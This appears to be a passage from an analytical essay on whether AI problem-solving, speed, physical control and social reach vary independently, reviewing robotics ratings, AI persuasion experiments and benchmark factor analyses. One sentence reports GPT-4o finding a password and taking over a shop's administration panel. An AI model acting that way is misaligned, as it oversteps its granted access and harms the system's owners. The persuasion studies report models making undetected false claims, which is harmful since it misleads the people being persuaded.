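The OECD has rated AI on nine abilities with scales from 1 to 5, where 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts both manipulation and robotic intelligence at level 2. Robots at this level can handle objects of various shapes in controlled settings with little clutter, if they have no time limit. A typical example is a robotic arm in a factory. To reach level 3 in manipulation, robots would have to cope with moderately cluttered and changing surroundings. On robotic intelligence, the OECD's experts thought robots could not yet reliably carry out tasks with several steps or work with people.

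These ratings do not show that physical ability lags behind problem-solving. The OECD also put problem-solving at level 2, and the same level on two of its scales need not represent the same amount of progress. The ratings also describe AI in November 2024, nearly two years ago.

More recent success rates do suggest a gap. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed at only 12 per cent of household tasks, although an AI system has performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, the success rate is 89.4 per cent.

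The summary attributes the difference between 12 and 89.4 per cent to the unpredictability of homes. The length of the tasks might also explain some of it. If a household job had 19 steps and a robot completed each one 89.4 per cent of the time, it would finish the job about 12 per cent of the time (0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12), even in a perfectly predictable home. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and homes probably make each one harder. But it suggests that making each step modestly more reliable could greatly increase the share of jobs completed. At 98 per cent per step, the robot would finish about 68 per cent of them.

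People can also make a robot's surroundings easier to work in. The OECD notes that robots can affect jobs well before they match human dexterity if a workplace standardises its objects and layout, as factories do. A robot that fails in a kitchen may work all day on an assembly line designed around it. A robot's success rate, like an agent's empowerment, therefore depends on both the robot and its surroundings.

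Robot success rates may also understate physical control, because a system doesn't need a robot body to operate machinery. Computers already run power stations, warehouses and much laboratory equipment. The summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* gives a success rate of about 66 per cent for AI agents on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks such as opening files and changing settings, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. These tasks are much simpler than running a power station, but an agent that can use a computer could also use the machines its operator has connected to that computer. Its physical control may therefore depend more on those connections than on its skill with objects.

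How much physical control adds also depends on the work. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics, machine vision and AI with a physical body. A system that writes excellent legal arguments would gain little from a robotic arm. But however well a system plans a kitchen renovation, it has to find a capable robot or persuade a person to fit the cupboards.

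## Is social reach a form of intelligence or a form of power?

A system that persuades someone to fit kitchen cupboards has social reach, even if only over that person. A television presenter can influence millions without being better than her viewers at solving problems, which makes reach look like power. But changing someone's mind in conversation takes skill, and that skill may well be related to intelligence.

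### Patel's argument

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such leaders are competent and clever. But people who imagine a superintelligent machine aren't imagining a more extreme Trump, so he concludes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

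Even if intelligence means only skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, he argues, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from such reasoning. Trump, for example, is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

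Patel claims that developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at these tasks isn't strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

Patel's first definition sounds almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but the Stalin example is a weaker objection to theirs. They score an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate, and Stalin commanded the Soviet state in only one. His average across other lives, such as a shepherd's or a clerk's, would depend on what he could do without his political office. The example counts mainly against judging people's intelligence by what they achieved in the one situation they were in.

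His remark that the physicists are not running the world is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose power and intelligence both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5. People five standard deviations above average in power, roughly one in 3.5 million, would average only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is an IQ of about 138, which some 50 million people would exceed. Intelligence could therefore contribute a lot to power without the most powerful people being the most intelligent. A commenter under Patel's original post asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That seems very unlikely, so some intelligence is probably necessary even if more of it doesn't keep helping.

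### Copies and institutions

Humans have to win other people's cooperation, but an AI system might get much of what it needs from copies of itself. A reply under a repost of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical group of thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model, with the same goals. Among humans, planning ability, physical control and social control usually belong to different people, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. The copies could combine all three without having to persuade each other. The commenter who asked about the president adds that AI systems can communicate more easily with each other than with humans and can share memories, so a single AI is already a collective.

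This seems right for work the copies can do among themselves, such as writing software or planning a campaign, but less convincing for things other people control. A thousand copies with one bank account still need the bank to accept their instructions, and a thousand copies of an applicant nobody trusts are no more likely to get the job than one. Copies also don't always share an aim, because two rival companies can run the same model and each will tell its copies to beat the other's.

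Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, but doubts that a single AI will do so by outthinking everyone. The commenters could accept much of this and still be alarmed, since a firm made of copies of an AI might be very hard to compete with.

Institutions can also lend AI systems their reach. A physicist with a good idea usually has to find her own audience, while a company can connect a new model to a search engine, an office program and a customer help line the week it comes out. Companies also have good reason to offer their best models widely. Ability and reach may therefore be more closely linked in AI systems than in people, which is a problem for Patel's comparison with physicists. But the company can remove these connections as easily as it made them, so much of the resulting power belongs to the company.

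In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They consider power the source of the risk, and argue that people can keep capability from turning into power by limiting what they let systems do. If they are right, a very persuasive model with no audience is much less worrying than a mediocre one that answers half the country's questions. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

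### Contacts, effect and persistence

Influence on a population can be written as a product of three quantities:

lasting influence = people contacted × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

If a long conversation changes the minds of 10 per cent of the people who have it, 1,000 conversations change 100 minds. A message that changes only 1 per cent of minds but reaches a million people changes 10,000. Even if half of the people persuaded by a conversation and only a tenth of those persuaded by the message still held their new opinion a year later, that would be 50 people for the conversations and 1,000 for the message.

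An ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more effect than a brilliant message with an ordinary audience, because audience size varies much more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

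The effect per person has to be interpreted carefully, because experiments often report it in points on a scale of agreement. An average rise of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved from 60 to 70 and nobody changed sides, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move. These two outcomes would have very different effects on an election.

### How persuasive is one conversation?

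*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with humans so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with either a human or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

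The human persuaders had strong incentives. One group was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

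| Persuaders | Number | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

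Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each reply, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness.

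The advantage over experts therefore seems to come largely from throughput. But the restriction changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects. The experimenters also disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. Debaters might have narrowed the gap if they could have pasted in prepared answers or spoken instead of typing.

The models also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a model gave an average of 21.3 pence more, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but in this experiment they had to persuade people by typing.

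In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 people and found that conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, so measuring opinions is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

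None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and many people give to charity without much persuading. Testing the prediction would require asking people to do something that clearly harms their interests, which would be hard to do ethically.

### Elections, adverts and accuracy

The large experiments of 2025 found smaller effects in some settings, and also showed that persuasion can reduce accuracy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. There were 2,306 American participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards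 her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. The effect was much smaller than the 13 points on British policies. Many Americans had probably settled on a presidential candidate long before the experiment, while fewer people have firm opinions about a particular policy. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and might respond differently in a real campaign.

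Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

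Persuasiveness depended more on training than on size. A model built with ten times the computing power was on average about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using this second model raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than 1 point.

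The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 29.7 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The averages were 9.4 points and 16 per cent.

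When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that lying does not help a model persuade. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. They are still a concern, because participants in the 2026 experiments were almost completely unable to notice them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two large 2025 studies, adds that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions.

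Newer language models have done better than older ones in comparisons with campaign adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 in experiments with about 10,400 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher supporting college aid for undocumented immigrants, and no better than real adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign adverts. That study covered only two issues, so the choice of topics may partly explain the difference.

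### How long the effect lasts

Much of a conversation's effect fades, but some of it can last a month or more. In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month. Chen and colleagues found that about 57 per cent remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left the AI about 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the donation experiment made a new choice about another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers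 had a detectable effect on it.

If opinions drifted back at a constant rate, an effect with a seventh of its strength left after ten months would have more than 80 per cent left after one month. The one-month figures are far lower. They come from different studies and older models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer.

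This matters for reach because a system that talks to the same people every week could renew its effect on them before that effect fades. We don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get used to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Why users times effect is the wrong sum

AI companies now have very large audiences. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them had a 13 per cent chance of changing their mind after a conversation, about 156 million people would do so. But the 13 per cent figure comes from paid research participants who talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes with a model instructed only to persuade them, and these conditions are mostly absent from ordinary chatbot use.

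People choose whether to talk to a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to theirs. In one campaign, they offered $1 to anyone who did. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

The researchers then estimated that if 130 million American adults saw the same advert, about 1.1 million conversations would follow. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would produce about 57,000 extra votes. Applying that effect to the whole audience would give 6.5 million votes, more than a hundred times too many. Even 57,000 may be too high, because people who answered the advert seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants in whom the researchers had measured the effect.

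They also estimated that each persuaded voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video adverts. For the video figure, they assumed that only 1 per cent of an advert's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate of 14 per cent would cut the video figure to about $7, making video cheaper than the chatbot. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect, and they acknowledge that both assumptions favour the chatbot.

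Competing messages reduce the effect further, because a voter may hear from both parties' chatbots. If the chatbots are equally persuasive and talk to equally many people, their effects should roughly cancel out. The party with more money for adverts or more volunteers to start conversations would then have the advantage, as it often does now.

A chatbot and its users have no common aim. One person wants a recipe, another wants help with a speech in favour of a new airport, and a third wants help with a letter against it. A model that helps both campaigners equally may influence many people without moving public opinion in either direction.

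The model's owner could change this, though. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt contests of persuasion by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If a change to a model with 1.2 billion users moved one in a thousand of them in the same direction, it would move 1.2 million people. The model wouldn't have to be especially persuasive, and people might have difficulty noticing such a small change in their own conversations.

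AI removes one old limit on contacts, the supply of people willing to do the talking. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, points out that AI systems don't get tired and often cost less per conversation. The canvassers received £140 an hour, so ten minutes of conversation cost about £23. Running the model for one of Chen and colleagues' chats cost about 5 cents. When AI conversations are this cheap, the scarce resource is the listener's attention. Login checks and other verification also restrict whom a system can contact, and platforms may well tighten them as AI improves.

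### Do larger groups solve harder problems?

Reach might also make a system better at solving problems if contact with many people brings in new ideas. Patel makes a similar point about societies. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes, because clever people also benefit those around them. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

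Anthropologists have studied whether the number of people matters too. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies to test the theory that larger populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill when an expert dies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. If the same relationship holds at every population size, doubling the population adds about a quarter to the number of kinds of tool.

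Contact between islands may matter as well. Yap, with about 4,800 people and a lot of contact with its neighbours, had 43 kinds of tool. Manus was more isolated and had only 28, although its population was nearly three times as large.

Ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii, by far the largest, strongly influences the result. The causation could also run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues criticised the theory more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that its models rely on doubtful assumptions about how people learn from each other, and that studies of other societies, especially hunter-gatherers, often don't find the same pattern. In some of those studies, the environment predicts toolkits better than population does.

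A larger group may be better at solving problems, but the effect seems modest and isn't well established. Any such effect depends on people learning from each other, which is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to social reach. Social reach doesn't require this learning, since a broadcaster can reach millions of listeners without learning anything from them.

A chatbot is in a better position than a broadcaster to learn from its audience because its users write back. *Artificial Influence* describes a system that encourages patients to exercise and adjusts its messages according to what has worked with all its other patients, possibly more of them than any doctor will ever see. A company with a billion users has the material to improve its model, but a language model normally doesn't change as a result of its conversations unless the developer collects them and uses them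 in training.

### Which part belongs to the system?

Social reach is mostly a form of power, but the effect of each conversation depends partly on skill. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people were paired at random, so the persuaders had similar audiences and the differences in their results came mostly from what they wrote. Developers can train this skill, and a model would keep it if another company bought the model.

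However, persuasion involves knowing relevant facts and choosing good arguments, which are close to problem-solving, but also writing a lot very quickly. When the speed and length of their responses were restricted, the models were about as persuasive as well-prepared human experts. That is impressive, but it isn't evidence of superhuman insight into how people think.

The number of contacts a system has depends mostly on distribution. If OpenAI replaced its model with a slightly worse one, nearly all of its 1.2 billion users would still be there the next day, while a new company with an identical model would start with none. Over a longer period, a better model attracts more users, so ability has some influence on audience size. A very persuasive system might recruit its own audience, for example by writing an advert that gets 10 per cent of people to reply instead of 1 per cent, but it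 would still need an account, a budget and a platform that agreed to show the advert.

How long an effect lasts depends partly on the arguments and partly on what people hear afterwards, which the system usually doesn't control. The system also only partly controls how much people trust it. The persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, which made the comparison fair but left out the authority and trust that Patel considers the main source of power. A message can be unusually effective when it comes from a friend or a doctor. The same model might therefore have more influence on people who have relied on it for years than on strangers in a survey.

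## Do these dimensions vary independently in AI systems?

A model that people have relied on for years probably came from a large company, which could also afford to train it well and run it on fast chips. If that is typical, problem-solving ability, speed and social reach are different things that nearly always rise together, and anyone who knows how well a system solves problems can make a fair guess at the other two. Nobody seems to have collected the data that would settle this. Researchers do have many AI test scores, which are strongly correlated with each other.

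### One number accounts for most of the scores

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The company behind the leaderboard runs the same tests on models from many developers. Zhu chose twelve benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, research physics, instruction-following and four that simulate paid or multi-step work. Only 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve.

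The first principal component of these scores is the weighted sum that captures the most variation among models. If each of the 12 benchmarks counts as one unit of variance, the component's eigenvalue was 9.53, so it accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variance.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, comparing the eigenvalues with those of random numbers in a table of the same size. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 for standing out from chance, so Zhu kept only one factor.

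*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The scores came from the same leaderboard, though, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one kind of test is therefore a good guide to its rank on another. In human intelligence testing, the first principal component, which is the single dimension that captures the most variation in scores, typically accounts for only 40 to 60 per cent of the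 variance.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. They then predicted scores with

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep it is for a particular benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. They say they treated capability as one number for simplicity, and don't believe it really is. The good fit suggests that the assumption is a decent approximation for the tests they used.

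### Evidence for further factors

The approximation fails in some consistent ways. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an analysis in which the first component captured about half the variance. Systems scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

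This second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. They also used Epoch AI's data, so this is partly the same evidence.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divides models by release date and analyses their scores on four benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80 per cent over the next six months, and to 64 per cent from September 2024, when reasoning models began to appear. Krakauer suggests that developers had started to specialise.

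The last figure, 64 per cent, comes from only four models. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would produce a first component of about 60 per cent on average by chance, so we can conclude very little from it. When Krakauer instead added models to one growing sample in order of release, the first component never fell below 90 per cent and ended at 93.3 per cent. Scores close to the maximum also vary less, which can weaken correlations even if models haven't become more specialised.

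Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath the general one, but the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. If the benchmarks have equal weights, as these nearly did, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If these remainders also had equal variances, their average correlation would be exactly −1/4. It is more interesting that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

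In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of more than 4,000 openly available models, although many were variants of the same few. They compared six possible structures for the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred one with a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark. However, flexible structures still fitted well after they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, so the specific factors may not correspond neatly to the skills that the benchmarks are named after.

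Another way to look for further factors is to test whether they improve predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. On the four work-like benchmarks, the average explained 77 per cent of the variance and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

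That result held for linear learners, which predict with a weighted sum. It reversed for tree learners, which group the models by whether their scores exceed certain thresholds. The linear learners deserve more weight because they made smaller errors, and 96 configurations is not much data for a tree. Still, the result is weak evidence for extra dimensions because it depends on the choice of learner.

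The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one factor in 12 tests, three in 27 and eight in 44, using different models and methods. Benchmark scores seem to have one strong factor and some real structure beyond it, but there is no agreed way to count the other factors.

### How release dates inflate a general factor

Suppose a school gives spelling and long-jump tests to children aged 6 to 16. Older children do better at both, so the scores will correlate strongly across the whole school, even if they are unrelated among the ten-year-olds. Pooling the age groups in the Scottish reaction-time study also strengthened the correlation between reaction time and reasoning.

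An AI model's release date works much like a child's age. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period tend to have higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If n tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Suppose that release date accounts for half the variance in each of twelve benchmarks, and that the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Each would correlate with date at about 0.71, and any two would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The first principal component would then account for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54 per cent, of the total variance, even though, among models released on the same day, a model's score on one benchmark would not predict its score on any other.

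Half is a realistic figure, because date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each of five benchmarks in Krakauer's data. But 54 per cent is well below the 79.4 per cent Zhu found, so date probably isn't the whole explanation.

Zhu tested this by calculating how much better or worse each configuration scored than its release date would predict, then repeating the factor analysis on these differences. This analysis used only the variance that the benchmarks share. With three factors extracted, the first factor accounted for 59.6 per cent of this common variance, down from 74.5 per cent.

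The size of that drop is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the adjustment may have made no difference. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment and found that the first component's share of total variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A single dominant factor remained in both studies.

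Newer models also have better data and training methods, so adjusting for release date removes real improvements along with any coincidences of timing. The adjustment is meant to show whether models of about the same age that do well on one test also do well on others, and they seem to.

Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with size, while most of their benchmark-specific factors hardly changed.

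Speed and social reach would have the same problem. Chips get faster and chatbots gain users each year, so a sample covering several years would probably show speed and reach rising with problem-solving quality. To find out whether a better model is usually faster or more widely used, researchers would need to compare models released within a few months of each other.

### What the benchmarks leave out

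None of these studies tests whether speed, physical control or social reach varies independently, because the benchmarks don't measure them. The twelve benchmarks in Zhu's analysis measure accuracy, the share of tasks completed, knowledge with a penalty for made-up answers, or ratings from comparisons of finished work. A model gets the same mark for its answer to a physics problem whether it takes a second or an hour. A slow model might fail a task with a time limit, but its score wouldn't show whether it ran out of time or answered wrongly.

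Some of the tasks require tools, such as a computer's command line, but every model gets the same ones, so the data contain no differences in physical control. The data also don't include audience size.

Ho and colleagues' capability number predicts models' "time horizons" well, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. A time horizon is how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which might be ten seconds or ten hours.

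Even if someone added a speed test, a factor analysis could easily miss it. Suppose three problem-solving tests all correlate with each other at 0.8. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87 per cent, of the variance, and its eigenvalue is 2.6. If we add a speed test that is uncorrelated with the other three, the first component's eigenvalue stays at 2.6, but the total variance rises from 3 to 4, so its share falls to 65 per cent. The speed test forms its own component, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

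A common rule, known as Kaiser's, keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1, which would discard speed. Parallel analysis would usually discard it too, since random numbers tend to produce a second eigenvalue slightly above 1. Here is what happens with different sets of tests, if every test of speed, control or reach is uncorrelated with the problem-solving tests:

| Tests | First component's share | Second eigenvalue | Factors kept by Kaiser's rule |
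|---|---|---|---|
| 3 problem-solving | 87% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 problem-solving, 1 speed | 65% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 problem-solving, 2 speed (correlated at 0.8) | 52% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 problem-solving, 1 each of speed, control and reach | 43% | 1.0 | 1 |

In the last row, the systems differ in four independent ways, yet the rule gives one factor. Speed appears as a second factor only when two tests measure it. Factor analysis identifies variance that several tests share, so it treats anything measured by only one test as specific to that test, just as it would the effect of a badly worded question. Adding a single independent speed test therefore wouldn't lower the share of common variance, the figure Zhu adjusted for date.

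The first component can also account for a high share of the variance even when one dimension is independent. If twelve problem-solving tests correlated with each other at 0.8 and a thirteenth test measured speed and was uncorrelated with the rest, the first component would still account for 75 per cent. Haznitrama and colleagues found the same figure without any speed test.

Standard benchmarks can miss some abilities. In one study, ten models took three tests from neuropsychology, and their combined score correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to complete a grid of patterns, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, this low correlation could be due to chance, or it may reflect how poorly some of them handled images.

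### Why the dimensions might rise together

Money is the most obvious common cause. A developer with a bigger budget can train a better model, run it on faster chips, connect it to more equipment and offer it free to more people. As with release date, this can make quality and reach correlate across developers even if neither affects the other.

Using more computing power can also improve one dimension while worsening another, since larger models and longer reasoning usually give better answers but take more time. Across the six settings of four models in Lin and Wang's test of timed decisions, response time and untimed accuracy have a correlation of about 0.7, so the slower settings tended to be more accurate. This sample is far too small to establish a general pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that better models are also faster.

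Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at many unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Burnham says benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but he sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

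The contingent explanation is more plausible for physical control and social reach. Better reasoning may well help a model with both law and chemistry, but it doesn't give the model control of a warehouse of robots or put it on a billion phones. Somebody has to pay for those separately, though the same company usually pays for all of them.

A general factor can also appear without any single cause. Krakauer lists several such accounts from psychology, including Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory. If there were 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random 800 of them, two tests would share about 640, so their scores would correlate at about 640/800 = 0.8. Three such tests would give the 87 per cent in the table above, although nothing in the system would correspond to a general ability.

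Another account, mutualism, holds that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary reads more, and what she reads helps her reason. The dimensions of AI systems could strengthen each other in a similar way. A good model attracts users, their subscriptions pay for chips, and the chips make the next model faster and better. A system might also use its strength in one dimension to gain in another, as when GPT-4o found a password and gained control of a shop's administration panel. Bostrom's idea of indirect reach relies on this process.

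How closely the dimensions correlate depends partly on how long it takes to convert one into another. An agent can use a password within seconds, but building a data centre takes years. We might therefore expect a new system from a small company to have high quality but little reach for quite a while, even if successful systems eventually acquire both.

### Correlated across models, separate in one

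In a hypothetical group of three companies, the smallest has a model that scores 40 on a reasoning test and writes 50 tokens a second, the next has one that scores 60 and writes 100, and the largest has one that scores 80 and writes 200. Across the three, test score and speed have a correlation of 0.98. If the smallest company then rents the largest one's chips, its model writes 200 tokens a second but still scores 40, and the correlation falls to zero.

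A correlation across models reflects what developers have chosen to build so far, so an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen to one model if she changes its chips. Correlations among benchmark scores may also depend on developers' choices. Hardy and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size and other features, models set up to follow instructions in conversation had a much higher instruction-following factor (by 1.82 units) but a lower factor for a kind of loosely structured reasoning (by 1.03). A strong general factor still linked the benchmarks overall. The study wasn't an experiment, and its estimate for reasoning was much less stable than the one for instruction-following.

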